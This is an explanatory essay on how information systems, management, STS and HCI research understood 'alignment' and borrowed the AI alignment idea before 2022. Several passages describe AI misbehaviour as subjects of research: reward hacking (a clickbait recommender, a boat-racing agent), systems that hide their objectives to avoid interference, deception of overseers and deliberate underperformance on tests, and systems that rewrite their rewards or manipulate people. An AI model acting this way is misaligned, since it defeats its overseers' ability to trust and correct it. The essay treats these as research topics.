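# How information systems, HCI, STS and management research took up the term "AI alignment" before and after 2022

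## What alignment means in machine learning, and what it already meant in four disciplines

In machine learning, AI alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers, its users or society intend. It is part of AI safety research, the wider effort to prevent AI systems from causing unintended harm. Researchers worried about very capable future machines brought the phrase into use in the mid-2010s, alongside the older term "value alignment", which means making a system's objectives match human values. Scholars in information systems, management, science and technology studies and human-computer interaction now also write about AI alignment. Several of these disciplines already used the word "alignment" for the fit between a firm's strategy and its computing, for pay schemes that give managers a reason to serve owners, or for the coordination that lets a scientist get an experiment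 done.

A news site's recommender illustrates the alignment problem in machine learning. The engineers want readers to find articles worth their time. They cannot measure that directly, so they train a model to predict how likely a given reader is to click on each article, and the site displays the articles with the highest predictions. But alarming headlines over thin stories attract clicks, and a click followed by three seconds of irritation counts the same as one followed by ten minutes of reading. The thin stories therefore rise to the top of the page, even as the predictions improve with more data. This is not a bug in the ordinary sense, since the software does what the engineers specified. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the measured objective without doing what people wanted.

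### Three senses inside machine learning

Definitions of AI alignment differ in their details, though most sound alike. Alignment is a relation between two things, so a definition has to specify what must be aligned and with what. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) found three different sets of answers to those two questions in the field's literature.

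In the sense called Task Reliability, an AI system is aligned if it does what people want it to do, and misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. Its behaviour, which researchers can measure locally, must match the developers' intentions. Teaching a language model to follow instructions and getting a vision model to describe pictures accurately both count as alignment in this sense. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper uses the term this way. It described language models that produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text as "not aligned with their users". Its remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. This method later spread the word "alignment" far beyond the field.

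Social Judiciousness sets a different test, under which a system is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society in the settings where people use it. This test covers the model together with the people, organisations and rules around it, which scholars call a "sociotechnical" system, and its standard comes from outside the developer's organisation. Jha and colleagues distinguish two sources of trouble. Biased or unrepresentative training data can reproduce old prejudices in new decisions, as when a face-recognition system works worse on darker-skinned people. Or the system may work well but be used by someone who means harm, such as a powerful actor who uses a recommender to shape the preferences of the less powerful.

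The remaining sense, Takeover Avoidance, is the oldest of the three uses of the phrase "AI alignment". Jha and colleagues trace it to around 2016. It concerns future systems at or above human ability. Such a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world, and researchers in this tradition fear that it would have an incentive to hide its objective until people could no longer interfere. The system counts as aligned if the target it optimises for does not lead to a takeover. Because no one yet has a generally superhuman system to study, these researchers work with stand-ins, usually the apparent goals or preferences of current models.

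Whether the news recommender is aligned depends on the sense used. Under Task Reliability, it is aligned if the publisher wanted only clicks. Under Social Judiciousness, it is misaligned if it feeds addiction or polarisation, whatever the publisher wanted. The question hardly arises for someone concerned with takeover, since a model that ranks headlines has no long-term plan to hide.

Jha and colleagues also argue that progress in one sense of alignment can be a setback in another. Reducing a model's hallucinations, or confident false statements, will please a researcher worried about misinformation but may not please one worried about AI takeover, because a model with more accurate knowledge, including of its own situation, is better able to deceive its overseers or deliberately underperform in a test. Similarly, developers who train a model until its visible reasoning contains nothing objectionable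 get the outputs they asked for, but they may also get a model that hides its intent.

These mechanisms are plausible, but Jha and colleagues don't measure them, and they leave the question of how often reducing hallucinations increases the capacity to scheme to future research. They also infer that no single ideal could unite the others because an intervention can help one and harm another. This seems too quick, since a drug can help the heart and harm the liver, yet doctors manage with one concept of health whose parts trade off. The objection doesn't affect their simpler point that the three senses of "alignment" concern different objects (a behaviour, a deployment and an optimisation target), so two laboratories can both report progress on it without having studied the same thing.

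Nor is three the only possible count. Grietzer (2024), in an essay for the AI Objectives Institute that drew on Jha's internal notes, listed six problems that people in AI risk circles call "the Alignment Problem":

- avoiding takeover by AI agents
- making AI reasoning intelligible to people
- getting systems to solve problems as specified
- protecting human agency
- teaching advanced agents a human utility function
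- securing good outcomes for society in the long run

Grietzer complained that the shared name lets people skip an argument. Treating the six as one problem assumes some theory of how they connect, for instance that an AI agent that has learned human values will therefore leave humanity in charge and bring about a good future. Grietzer associated that assumption with a research group at Berkeley in the late 2010s, and replied that understanding someone's values is different from caring about them. The essay also explains a long-running dispute in which many mainstream researchers count better task performance as alignment work, while people at the core of the AI risk community dismiss it as ordinary capability research with a safety label.

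### Four disciplines

Scholars in the four other disciplines therefore borrowed a term whose meaning machine learning researchers had not agreed on, and they interpreted it in light of how their own fields already used the word.

Information systems (IS) is the business-school discipline that studies how organisations build, adopt and use computing. Its researchers survey executives and write case studies of companies, and *MIS Quarterly* is one of its leading journals. Management research studies organisations, strategy and work more generally, and much of its theory appears in the *Academy of Management Review*.

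Science and technology studies (STS) is the social study of how people make science and technology and how both affect society. Its researchers often spend long periods in laboratories, observing and interviewing people. Human-computer interaction (HCI) studies how people use computers and designs ways for them to do so. It is the closest of the four disciplines to computer science, and its researchers build and test systems as well as observe.

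### The firm and its computers

Many IS papers have "alignment" in their titles. As early as the mid-1980s, executives in surveys ranked fitting computing to the business among their main concerns. Henderson and Venkatraman (1990), in *Strategic Alignment*, proposed a model of that fit, and the 1993 version became standard. They observed that firms had first used computers to automate accounting and payroll, then to run operations, and were now using them to compete. They argued that it therefore no longer made sense for a technology department merely to serve a strategy written elsewhere.

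Their model divides the firm's choices into four domains. Business strategy covers the markets a firm enters, the competences that set it apart, and its alliances and joint ventures. Organisational infrastructure and processes cover reporting lines, workflows and skills. The other two domains are the technology counterparts of these. IT strategy covers which technologies the firm will draw on, what it wants them to be especially good at, and whom it will partner with or buy from. IT infrastructure and processes cover system architecture, the routines for developing and maintaining systems, and the skills of the technical staff.

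Two relationships link the domains. Strategic fit connects a firm's external position in the market to its internal arrangements, and functional integration connects its business side to its technology side. On the technology side, American Express's decision to invest in electronic imaging, so that customers would get copies of their receipts with the monthly statement, was external, or IT strategy, because it set the company's travel services apart from competitors'. How the company ran its data centres was internal, or IT infrastructure. Eastman Kodak's decision to hand its data centres to IBM was also strategy, because it was a choice between making and buying, whereas deciding how far to centralise software development across its business units was an internal matter.

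Henderson and Venkatraman warned against checking the fit of only two domains at a time, because what suits one pair can conflict with what suits another. A retailer's plan for home delivery might suit its new software, and the software might suit its data centre, while warehouses and staff remain organised around shops. They reserved the term "strategic alignment" for the fit among all the domains. The 1993 version described four routes through the model, and in two of them IT strategy leads and the business follows, so alignment in this sense meant more than making IT serve the business.

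Estimates of how much research followed vary with the sources searched and the counting method. *A Meta-model of Alignment* reports that a 2007 bibliography listed 150 papers from just over a quarter of a century. For *MIS Quarterly Research Curation on Information Systems Alignment* (2019, updated September 2023), Benbya, Leidner and Preston searched only *MIS Quarterly* for "alignment" and near-synonyms such as fit, linkage, congruence and harmony, and found 67 articles. They then read the abstracts and excluded articles that used the words only colloquially, which left 34 published between the journal's first issue and July 2023. This count covers business-IT alignment, not AI alignment in the machine-learning sense.

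Of those 34 articles, 27 studied whole organisations. Fifteen relied on surveys and other quantitative data, and 13 on case studies. Researchers commonly sent matched questionnaires to a firm's technology managers and its business managers. Benbya and colleagues found that the field had settled on three dimensions of alignment. Strategic alignment concerns plans, operational alignment concerns infrastructure and business processes, and social alignment concerns values and shared understanding between technology and business executives.

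They also found that the idea had changed over four decades. Early researchers treated alignment as a state that a firm reaches once its technology strategy conforms to its business strategy. Later researchers treated it as a process in which each strategy keeps adjusting to the other, a view Benbya and colleagues describe as "bidirectional". A few years later, HCI researchers used the same word for alignment between people and AI systems.

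The evidence that alignment improves firm performance is mixed. A 2014 meta-analysis found a positive relationship across studies, though strategic alignment was associated with worse performance in some situations, perhaps because planning had used up the resources. Benbya and colleagues conclude that periods of misalignment benefit firms because they prompt adjustments. *A systematic literature review on business-IT misalignment research* (Őri and Szabó, 2024) reviewed 62 publications on misalignment and found no generally accepted definition of it. The review rates Henderson and Venkatraman's model the most influential in the field.

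### Owners and managers

Management scholars took their sense of alignment from economics. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service and delegates some authority to decide. Shareholders and the managers who run their company are the standard pair. If both parties look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. This is the principal-agent problem, and Jensen and Meckling gave it a price:

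agency costs = monitoring costs + bonding costs + residual loss

The principal pays for monitoring, which includes budget limits, pay rules and operating rules as well as observation. The agent pays for bonding, meaning guarantees of good conduct. The residual loss is the money value of the remaining gap between the agent's decisions and those that would have served the principal best. A sensible principal accepts some of this gap rather than aiming for perfect alignment, because past a certain point narrowing it costs more than the loss it prevents.

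Jensen and Meckling wrote of limiting "divergences" from the principal's interest. *Agency Theory* (Eisenhardt, 1989), a review for organisation scholars, explicitly uses the language of alignment, summarising their argument as showing how share ownership "aligns managers' interests with those of owners". In Eisenhardt's account, the problem arises when the two parties' goals conflict and the principal cannot easily verify what the agent is doing. Her example is a company scientist who spends working hours on a private project so complex that management cannot tell it from company work.

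The principal then has two remedies. One is to invest in information, through reporting procedures, budgets or a board of directors, and pay for behaviour, as a salary does. The other is to pay for outcomes, through commissions or stock options. Eisenhardt explains that outcome-based pay aligns the agent's preferences with the principal's because the rewards of both depend on the same actions. But outcomes also depend on competitors, governments and the economy, so the agent carries risks that no effort can remove, and the more uncertain the outcome, the more it costs to shift that risk to the agent. Behaviour-based pay suits work that someone can specify in advance, such as a shop cashier's, and outcome-based pay suits an entrepreneur's.

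Management writers commonly call the result "incentive alignment", which TheoryHub's *Agency Theory* describes as the condition in which the agent's best response is to act in the principal's interest. The agent need not want what the principal wants. Eisenhardt allows that agents may come to share the principal's goals in firms with a strong shared culture, where goal conflict fades and monitoring matters less. This is goal alignment in the literal sense, and it is easy to confuse with incentive alignment because a well-paid manager and a loyal one behave alike as long as the pay scheme holds. Among the theory's critics, the sociologist Charles Perrow called it one-sided because it focuses on agents who cheat principals and neglects principals who exploit workers. Eisenhardt concluded that the evidence supported the theory, particularly in combination with other perspectives.

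### Making research doable

In STS, the term came from the study of cancer laboratories. In 1987 the sociologist Joan Fujimura analysed how scientists construct problems they can carry out, and concluded that a problem is "do-able" when scientists can align tasks across three levels of organisation. These levels are the experiment, which is a set of tasks; the laboratory, with the staff, equipment and budget to perform them; and the wider social world of funders, colleagues, suppliers and audiences. Fujimura called the planning and coordination that connect the levels "articulation", and illustrated it with antibody research at a biotechnology company.

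*Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Fahimi, Russo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the scheme with a doctoral student in computer science who wants to find out whether a method for explaining a model's outputs helps real users. The student takes a course in user research, designs a study, recruits participants and finds a recorder and transcription software. These steps cover the experiment and the laboratory. The student also picks an explanation technique that computer scientists already accept, in a field that regards user studies as valid evidence, and connects the project to public worries about opaque algorithms. If the supervisor has no time, the student must do more articulation work, perhaps by sending video updates instead of asking for meetings. If important people in the social world refuse to cooperate, the project is not doable, even if the idea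 is good.

Fujimura's follow-up study, *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), showed the same process across a whole field. Fujimura argued that the theory of cancer genes spread through American laboratories in the 1980s partly because it came packaged with standard DNA techniques. Laboratories that adopted the package got problems they could solve within a grant period. The US National Institutes of Health funded 54 projects on these genes in 1983, for $5.5 million, and 648 in 1987, for $103.2 million. Some of that growth may be relabelling, since the agency had only created the category in 1983, but other signs, such as the change of leadership at the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center, also suggest that the theory was spreading.

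Borst, Wehrens and colleagues (2023) still use this older sense in *What makes knowledge translation work in practice?*, where they apply it to a health-policy project in Cameroon, Jordan and Nigeria. They understand alignment as constant organising and reorganising between levels. In Jordan, for instance, the team merged its workshop with one that another organisation had planned, so that the same people would not have to attend two meetings.

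Fahimi and colleagues apply it to AI itself. They interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe, most of them collaborators on one EU-funded project, about research on fair algorithms, and found that grant proposals, staffing, data and deadlines limited how far they could take up more socially oriented work. The sample is small and closely connected. A keyword search on the history of the term would return this paper because it discusses both AI and alignment, even though it has nothing to do with AI alignment.

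### Similar work under other names

HCI researchers were working on the fit between machines and people long before they called it alignment. Their nearest counterpart to value alignment is value sensitive design. Friedman, Kahn and Borning define it in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* as a way of designing technology that systematically accounts for human values throughout the design process. They wrote the chapter for a volume on HCI in management information systems, so the two fields already overlapped at least partly.

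Value sensitive design combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. For web browser cookies, where the value at stake is informed consent, designers work out what consent to a cookie would require (conceptual), study what users understand and care about (empirical), and examine which browser features help or hinder consent (technical). They repeat these investigations instead of settling the values once at the start. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) described 14 methods.

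Value sensitive design also treats people who never use a product as stakeholders. In an example from TechTarget's *value sensitive design VSD*, the person making a mobile phone call is a direct stakeholder, and the people nearby who have to listen are indirect ones. In a more serious case from Friedman and colleagues, a large office display shows the public space outside, like a window. It may benefit the office worker, but it raises a privacy question for the people on the screen, who are not users of the display.

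In 1986, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman addressed a narrower problem, describing two gulfs between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution separates what the person wants to do from the actions the machine offers, as when a reader wants fewer celebrity stories but finds no control on the news site for saying so. The gulf of evaluation separates the machine's actual state from what the person can perceive and make sense of, as when a reader presses "not interested" and cannot tell whether anything has changed. Norman pointed out that designers can bridge the gulfs by moving the system closer to the user, and users can bridge them by learning to think in the system's terms. The gulfs don't cover whether the user's goal is a good one, which is the kind of question that value sensitive design addresses.

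### What must fit, what it must fit, and who judges

The two questions that Jha and colleagues ask about machine learning also apply to the older senses of "alignment". When a word moves between fields, it also matters who decides whether the fit is good. Sources seldom state this outright, so the last column of the table is partly interpretation.

| Sense | What must fit | What it must fit | Who judges |
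|---|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability (machine learning) | A model's measurable behaviour | Developers' intentions | Developers, often through users' ratings |
| Social Judiciousness (machine learning) | A deployed system in its setting | An external moral or social standard | Open to dispute |
| Takeover Avoidance (machine learning) | The optimisation target of a future system | Any target without a takeover | Safety researchers, using stand-ins |
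| Business-IT alignment (IS) | IT strategy and infrastructure | Business strategy and organisation, and the reverse | Executives, and researchers who survey them |
| Incentive alignment (management) | An agent's actions | The principal's interests | The principal |
| Fujimura's alignment (STS) | Tasks in experiment, laboratory and social world | One another | Everyone whose cooperation the work needs |
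| Value sensitive design (HCI) | A technology's design | Values of users and bystanders | Designers, after studying those people |
| Norman's gulfs (HCI) | An interface | A user's goals and understanding | The user |

Task Reliability most closely resembles agency theory. Both concern how a party can get its intentions carried out, and neither gives much weight to anyone outside the relationship. However, Eisenhardt's agent has interests before signing a contract, and the contract only changes which actions serve them, whereas training shapes whatever objectives a model has. Social Judiciousness is closer to value sensitive design because both take bystanders into account, but value sensitive design includes a procedure for finding out what bystanders value, while Social Judiciousness is only a standard.

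Business-IT alignment and Fujimura's alignment are further from the machine learning meaning because neither has a fixed target. A firm may change its strategy to suit its technology, and a scientist may change the research question to suit the grant. Such changes would count as cheating under Task Reliability, but in IS and STS they are a normal way to achieve alignment.

People who hold these positions could agree on every fact about the news recommender and still disagree about whether it is aligned. Its clicks sell advertising, so the publisher's executives may regard it as a clear example of technology that fits business strategy. A sociologist in Fujimura's tradition would notice that click data come free with every visit and that advertisers already accept them, which makes predicting clicks a doable problem and predicting worthwhile reading much less doable. A value sensitive designer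 would want to hear from the readers and from the people in the alarming stories.

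## The first borrowings from AI safety, 2015 to 2021

### Where the phrase came from

The earliest known paper to use "value alignment" for a problem with machines is *User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Schachter, 2002), which applied the principal-agent problem from economics to a user who delegates a task to software. Software makes the problem harder because a program can perceive and do little in the world, so the user and the program don't even represent the task in the same way. Shapiro and Schachter identified conditions that trust between such different parties requires, and proved that it is always possible to create them.

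The paper was part of *Safe Learning Agents*, an AAAI symposium on learning machines that also included work on a car that adapts to its driver and on the "social pathologies" of adaptive software. Few researchers followed up on the paper. Nearly two decades later, a contributor to a thread on the forum LessWrong, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, counted 18 citations and could not tell whether the paper had influenced the people who revived the phrase.

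That revival began in November 2014. *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), an essay for the debate website Edge, compared the fear of an AI takeover to religious superstition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied that the danger came from machines' skill at making decisions in pursuit of a badly specified goal, and had nothing to do with their becoming conscious. In a passage that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute reproduced, Russell wrote that a machine's utility function, the score it is designed to maximise, "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race".

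It is less clear who coined the name. In another forum thread, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, recalled that Russell suggested the term to the institute in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. Another contributor asked Russell about this at an event, and he denied coining it. Both accounts may be accurate, since Russell could have passed on a phrase he did not invent. MIRI's drafts of its research agenda are firmer evidence than memory. According to the same staff member, they still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. MIRI left out the word "value" because it did not want readers to think that teaching a machine human values was the whole problem.

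For the next few years the term circulated mainly among people who already worked on AI risk. According to the LessWrong thread on "AI safety", Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI adopted it in 2015, the researcher Paul Christiano used it in 2016, and a newsletter and a dedicated forum put "alignment" in their names in 2018. These are insiders' recollections and are more useful for establishing dates than for deciding who influenced whom.

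### What outsiders could read

Russell made the case to a wider audience in a 2015 essay, also for Edge. He argued that AI researchers had always taken the goal as given and worked on pursuing it better. If the results were terrible, they could blame the goal and call the decisions excellent. Russell rejected this excuse because nobody would accept it from a person. One remedy was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers what that person is trying to achieve. A domestic robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that the owner values coffee in the morning, without learning to want coffee itself.

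Russell admitted that this would be difficult because people are inconsistent and weak-willed, and their values differ from place to place. But the essay also gave reasons for optimism, including the huge written and filmed record of what people do and how others react. Russell expected the work to make moral philosophy "a key industry sector" and thought the results might instruct people as well as robots.

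By January 2017 the programme had been summarised in three sentences on a conference slide, which the Future of Life Institute (2017), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, put online. The robot's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human values. The robot is initially uncertain what those values are. Human behaviour is the best source of information about them. The robot therefore has a reason to keep watching and asking, because it can never be sure that it has understood.

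Readers from other fields had trouble with the word "value". A reply to Russell on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, reported that AI researchers, when pressed on what they meant by "value-aligned AI", typically answered "the user's values", whereas Russell had written of the values of the human race. The reply added that a political scientist or an economist would call what these researchers meant preferences. Russell later recommended speaking of human preferences too, in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, where he explains that he had meant "value" in the technical sense, the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise". Others doubted that alignment was fully attainable. When the Future of Life Institute collected reactions to its "Value Alignment Principle", the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio objected that the principle's word "assured" was too strong, because machine learning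 may be unable to pick up much of what is innate in people.

Three publications then made the idea accessible to other disciplines. Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) was a trade book, though Russell never used "alignment" consistently and the subtitle refers to "the problem of control". Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) appeared in the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, also written for general readers, came out in October 2020. Business school scholars could now cite the idea without reading a machine learning paper, and the first review from information systems did so.

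### Contracts and reward functions

Before that review, the most developed exchange between AI safety and the study of organisations brought ideas into AI safety rather than out of it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) introduced AI researchers to the economics and law of contracts. Hadfield-Menell was a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Hadfield was a scholar of law and economics. They published a condensed version in 2019 at AIES, an AI ethics conference, and listed "value alignment" and "principal-agent problems" among its keywords.

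Their argument starts from the ideal of a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that specifies what the agent will receive for every action in every possible state of the world. Under such a contract, the agent's incentives match the principal's objective perfectly. A reward function, the rule that scores each of a learning system's actions in each situation, is meant to do the same for a machine. The alignment problem is then the gap between the rewards that designers wrote down and what the designers, users and others affected by the system value.

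Economists gave up on complete contracts long ago. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take the case of a buyer who promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. This sounds complete, but neither party means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. They found a counterpart in AI design for each of the usual reasons why contracts have gaps:

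| Why a contract has gaps | The counterpart in a reward function |
|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of every circumstance | Designers cannot think of every side effect |
| Careful thinking and drafting cost too much | Careful engineering costs too much |
| A court could not observe or verify some condition | Nobody yet knows how to make a system learn it |
| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | Designers plan to revise the rewards |
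| The parties expect a court to settle disputes | Designers expect a third party to fill the gap |
| A party gains by keeping something quiet | Designers hide information to improve learning, or a system hides it to protect its current rewards |

Some gaps are therefore deliberate, and better engineering would not remove the rest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled the targets that earned points without ever finishing the race.

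Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the analogy holds even though a machine, unlike an employee, brings no prior interests to the job that could set it against its designer. The machine pursues the *stated* reward. As soon as this differs from what the designer wanted, doing best by either party's measure comes at some cost to the other, even if the machine has no representation of the conflict. They call such systems "weakly strategic", and reserve "strongly strategic" for possible future systems that rewrite their rewards or manipulate people.

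Contract economics is of practical use in designing weakly strategic AI systems. If an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only one, a strong reward for that one draws effort away from the others. Paying teachers by test results encourages them to drill pupils for the test, so a fixed salary may serve the school better. Similarly, an AI designer may do better to weaken or omit the reward for a task that is easy to measure. Too strong a reward for speed could make a self-driving car less courteous to other drivers, and this courtesy is hard to measure but keeps traffic moving. On the news site, a weaker reward for clicks might let the system respond more to whatever faint signals the engineers have of worthwhile reading.

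A more radical remedy is to sell the firm to the agent. An owner collects all the returns and so has a reason to care about everything that affects them. A company cannot sell itself to an algorithm, but it can widen what the algorithm's rewards depend on. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a photo-tagging system's rewards might depend on advertising revenue, staff recruitment and bad publicity as well as accurate tags. Google's tagger had labelled Black people as gorillas, an error that probably hurt the company on all those measures. The weakness of the suggestion, which agency theorists would recognise, is that it aligns the system with the firm, and the firm's revenue is at best an indirect measure of the harm done to the people in the photographs.

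The advice for strongly strategic systems is more speculative. In one economic model, an agent gathers less information when it expects a well-informed principal to overrule it, which suggests that human oversight could make a capable system less inclined to learn. Another line of work deals with signals that only some agents can send without losing much. A well-aligned system loses little when it is corrected, since the human would have chosen much the same action, so a willingness to ask for human input might reveal alignment. But counting a system's questions would not be enough, because a badly aligned system could ask often about trivial matters and never about important ones.

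Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a lesson from law more important than all this. They borrow an example from earlier safety research in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase of water is later placed in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function covers only boxes. A person doing the same job under a contract that pays per box and does not mention vases would walk around the vase.

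Courts and communities read more into a contract than its words. A carrier's contract includes an implied term about not breaking things, and the carrier knows that ignoring it could lead to a deduction from pay, dismissal, a bad reputation or embarrassment. Both parties can sign an incomplete contract because they expect the same body of law and custom to fill the gaps reasonably. Law and custom also protect the carrier, who need not finish the job if the employer locks the door.

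The robot has no access to any of this. Programming a community's values into it would not help, in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's view, because that task is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. For example, nobody would care about the vase if the boxes held equipment for trauma patients, unless the vase was sacred and the patients believed that breaking it would anger the gods. A robot would instead need to be able, as people are, to predict which actions the surrounding community would condemn in the circumstances, and to count that condemnation against taking them. People do the second partly through guilt and shame, for which a designer could substitute a penalty in the reward function.

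Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish learning a community's norms from learning preferences, which was Russell's programme. A norm emerges from how a group behaves and cannot be reduced to its members' individual preferences. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer the proposal as a conjecture and built no system to test it. Language models trained on human writing have since made it much easier to predict when people would object, but a machine can predict an objection and still give it no weight. The proposal also has a moral problem, because a machine that learns to follow a community's set of norms "whatever its content" will follow cruel norms in a cruel community. By Jha and colleagues' test of Social Judiciousness, such a machine could be misaligned even when everyone around it approved.

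### A review of information systems journals

*Artificial intelligence value alignment principles* (Han and Nikou, 2021), a seven-page conference paper, was the first attempt to find out how far information systems (IS) had taken up the topic. Han and Nikou looked for research the discipline had published about AI and human values between 2000 and 2020. They searched four databases, and separately searched the eight journals that IS scholars consider their best and five AI journals in the field. They included only original studies in English that matched terms such as "artificial intelligence AND human value*" (the asterisk also matches "values").

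The search returned 327 articles. Han and Nikou excluded 302, some as duplicates. They most often excluded an article because it did not primarily deal with AI in the context of human values or because it focused mainly on ethical issues. They read the remaining 25 in full and found that none approached "AI and human value" in their sense. Most were about technical problems, such as classifying patents. They concluded that the discipline had contributed too little to understanding human values and value alignment.

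The result does not fully support that conclusion. Han and Nikou searched for "human value" and not for "alignment", so their count does not show how many IS papers used "alignment" in the machine learning sense. (A search for "alignment" alone would have returned too many papers on business-IT alignment.) They also deliberately excluded ethics, which they considered significant but outside their focus. They could therefore have excluded an IS article on biased hiring software even if it dealt with the gap between a system's objective and what people value. Readers cannot check the selection, because the paper had no room to list all 25 articles.

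Even the word "none" depends on a strict reading. According to Han and Nikou's own summary, Igor Aleksander warned in a 2017 article in the *Journal of Information Technology* that AI could seriously threaten humanity if algorithms were not aligned with values broader than "pragmatic efficiency", a worry close to Russell's. A 2003 article on meeting-scheduling software observed that such agents often interfere with people's ability to say how much control they want to keep. Another article that Han and Nikou discuss examined what "value" means for internet-connected devices and found social, economic and technical meanings, which shows how loosely the search term fitted the topic.

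Han and Nikou's reference list is better evidence of how the idea reached the discipline. They cite AI safety work including Russell's 2019 book, a 2011 report by Yudkowsky for MIRI under its earlier name, and an article by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in *Harvard Business Review*. They cite Gabriel to argue that people's preferences are necessary but perhaps not sufficient as instructions for an AI, since what someone wants now may differ from what they want in the long run. They also cite Christian's view that technical solutions alone will not achieve alignment. None of these is a technical paper on how to make a system learn what people want. The idea reached this paper through books, essays and philosophy, though one short paper can't establish how a whole discipline learned of it.

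Han and Nikou also change what they borrow. They present three "AI value alignment principles" and credit them to Russell, but only the first two match his 2017 slide: the machine serves human values and is at first uncertain about them. They fold the slide's third idea, learning from behaviour, into the second principle. Their own third principle is that people "must learn to be better persons". Russell had hoped that the research might instruct humanity as a welcome by-product, whereas Han and Nikou make good behaviour part of the method, because a machine that learns from people will also learn their faults.

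The meaning of "value" also shifted. Han and Nikou first define human values in Russell's terms, as what people would prefer their lives to be like. They then list "essential value-goods" such as safety, healthcare, food and shelter, and meaningful work, and want designers to program machines explicitly to prioritise them. Russell's robot was supposed to find out what people prefer, and a list written in advance removes some of its uncertainty about those preferences. In the research agenda that follows, Han and Nikou ask which values matter most to which users in which cultures. These questions suit a discipline that studies technology in organisations. Han and Nikou call their own proposals tentative and possibly naive.

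### Delegation, augmentation and abstraction

The best-known IS and management papers on AI from 2021 fall just outside Han and Nikou's period, and they approached related problems through other concepts. Baird and Maruping (2021) objected in *The next generation of research on IS use* (*MIS Quarterly*) that their discipline still treated software as a passive tool that acts only when someone uses it, although newer software can take responsibility for tasks with ambiguous requirements and look for the best outcome under uncertainty. They therefore proposed studying delegation, both from people to software and from software to people. On the news site, an editor might leave the ranking of stories to the recommender, and the recommender might hand a doubtful story back to the editor.

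An ambiguous requirement is much the same as an incomplete contract, and a library catalogue files Baird and Maruping's article under agency theory. But neither the article's title nor its subject headings there include "alignment". Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted to know how to build a machine that fills gaps as a decent employee would, whereas Baird and Maruping wanted a theory of how people and such machines share work.

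In management research, Raisch and Krakowski (2021) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Management* that managers cannot separate automation, in which machines take over a task, from augmentation, in which people work closely with machines, because each affects the other over time and across the organisation. The article, published in the *Academy of Management Review*, responded to three business books that advised firms to prefer augmentation. Raisch and Krakowski argued that too much emphasis on either sets off a self-reinforcing cycle that harms the firm and society. For instance, if a news site's editors let a recommender choose the stories, they may lose the judgement needed to notice its bad choices, and the site then depends on it even more. The abstract does not use the word "alignment". The problem overlaps with human oversight in AI safety, but Raisch and Krakowski located it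 in how a firm divides its work, and a perfectly specified reward function would not solve it.

A workshop at the main IS conference in 2020 helps explain why the safety vocabulary had so little appeal. The workshop report, *Artificial Intelligence in Information Systems* (Ågerfalk, Conboy and colleagues, 2022), lists eight themes, including trust, accountability, the agency of AI systems and the "dark side" of AI (its harmful and unintended consequences). Alignment is not among them. One speaker, Kevin Crowston, called the prospect of general AI a distraction for IS researchers, at least in the near term, because a system that handles one narrow task can already change an organisation.

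That is a good reason for a discipline to ignore superintelligence, but not value alignment. Russell wrote in slides on the Future of Life Institute's website that value alignment is necessary "even for subintelligent systems" in human environments, and the box-carrying robot is not highly intelligent. Still, most people who used the term wrote about far more capable machines, so a reader who judged it by those writings could reasonably have ignored it.

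Scholars closer to science and technology studies had their own account of what a formal specification leaves out. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and three colleagues criticised the way computer scientists worked on fair algorithms. Abstraction, the habit of treating a component as a box with inputs and outputs, is basic to computing. Selbst and colleagues argued that it goes wrong when the property in question belongs to a whole social setting, and described five traps:

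- drawing the boundary around the model and leaving out the people who act on its outputs
- moving a system from one social context to another as if nothing had changed
- expecting a mathematical formula to capture a concept such as fairness, which people contest
- overlooking how a new technology alters the behaviour and values of those around it
- assuming that the best solution must involve technology at all

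An algorithm that predicts which defendants will reoffend illustrates the first trap. Its developers may equalise its error rates between groups, but judges decide how to use the scores and may follow them for some defendants and override them for others. The court's decisions can therefore be unfair even if the model is fair.

Selbst and colleagues agree with Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield that the essential information lies outside the specification, but differ on how to use it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would have the machine learn to predict the community's verdict. For Selbst and colleagues, a concept such as fairness takes part of its meaning from the procedures through which people argue about it, so even a correct prediction would not replace a hearing. At a hearing, the carrier who breaks a vase can explain that the patients could not wait, and the owner can answer. Hadfield-Menell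 and Hadfield recognise that courts do this for people, but leave open whether robots would need legal institutions of their own.

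## What changed in 2022, and what publication counts show

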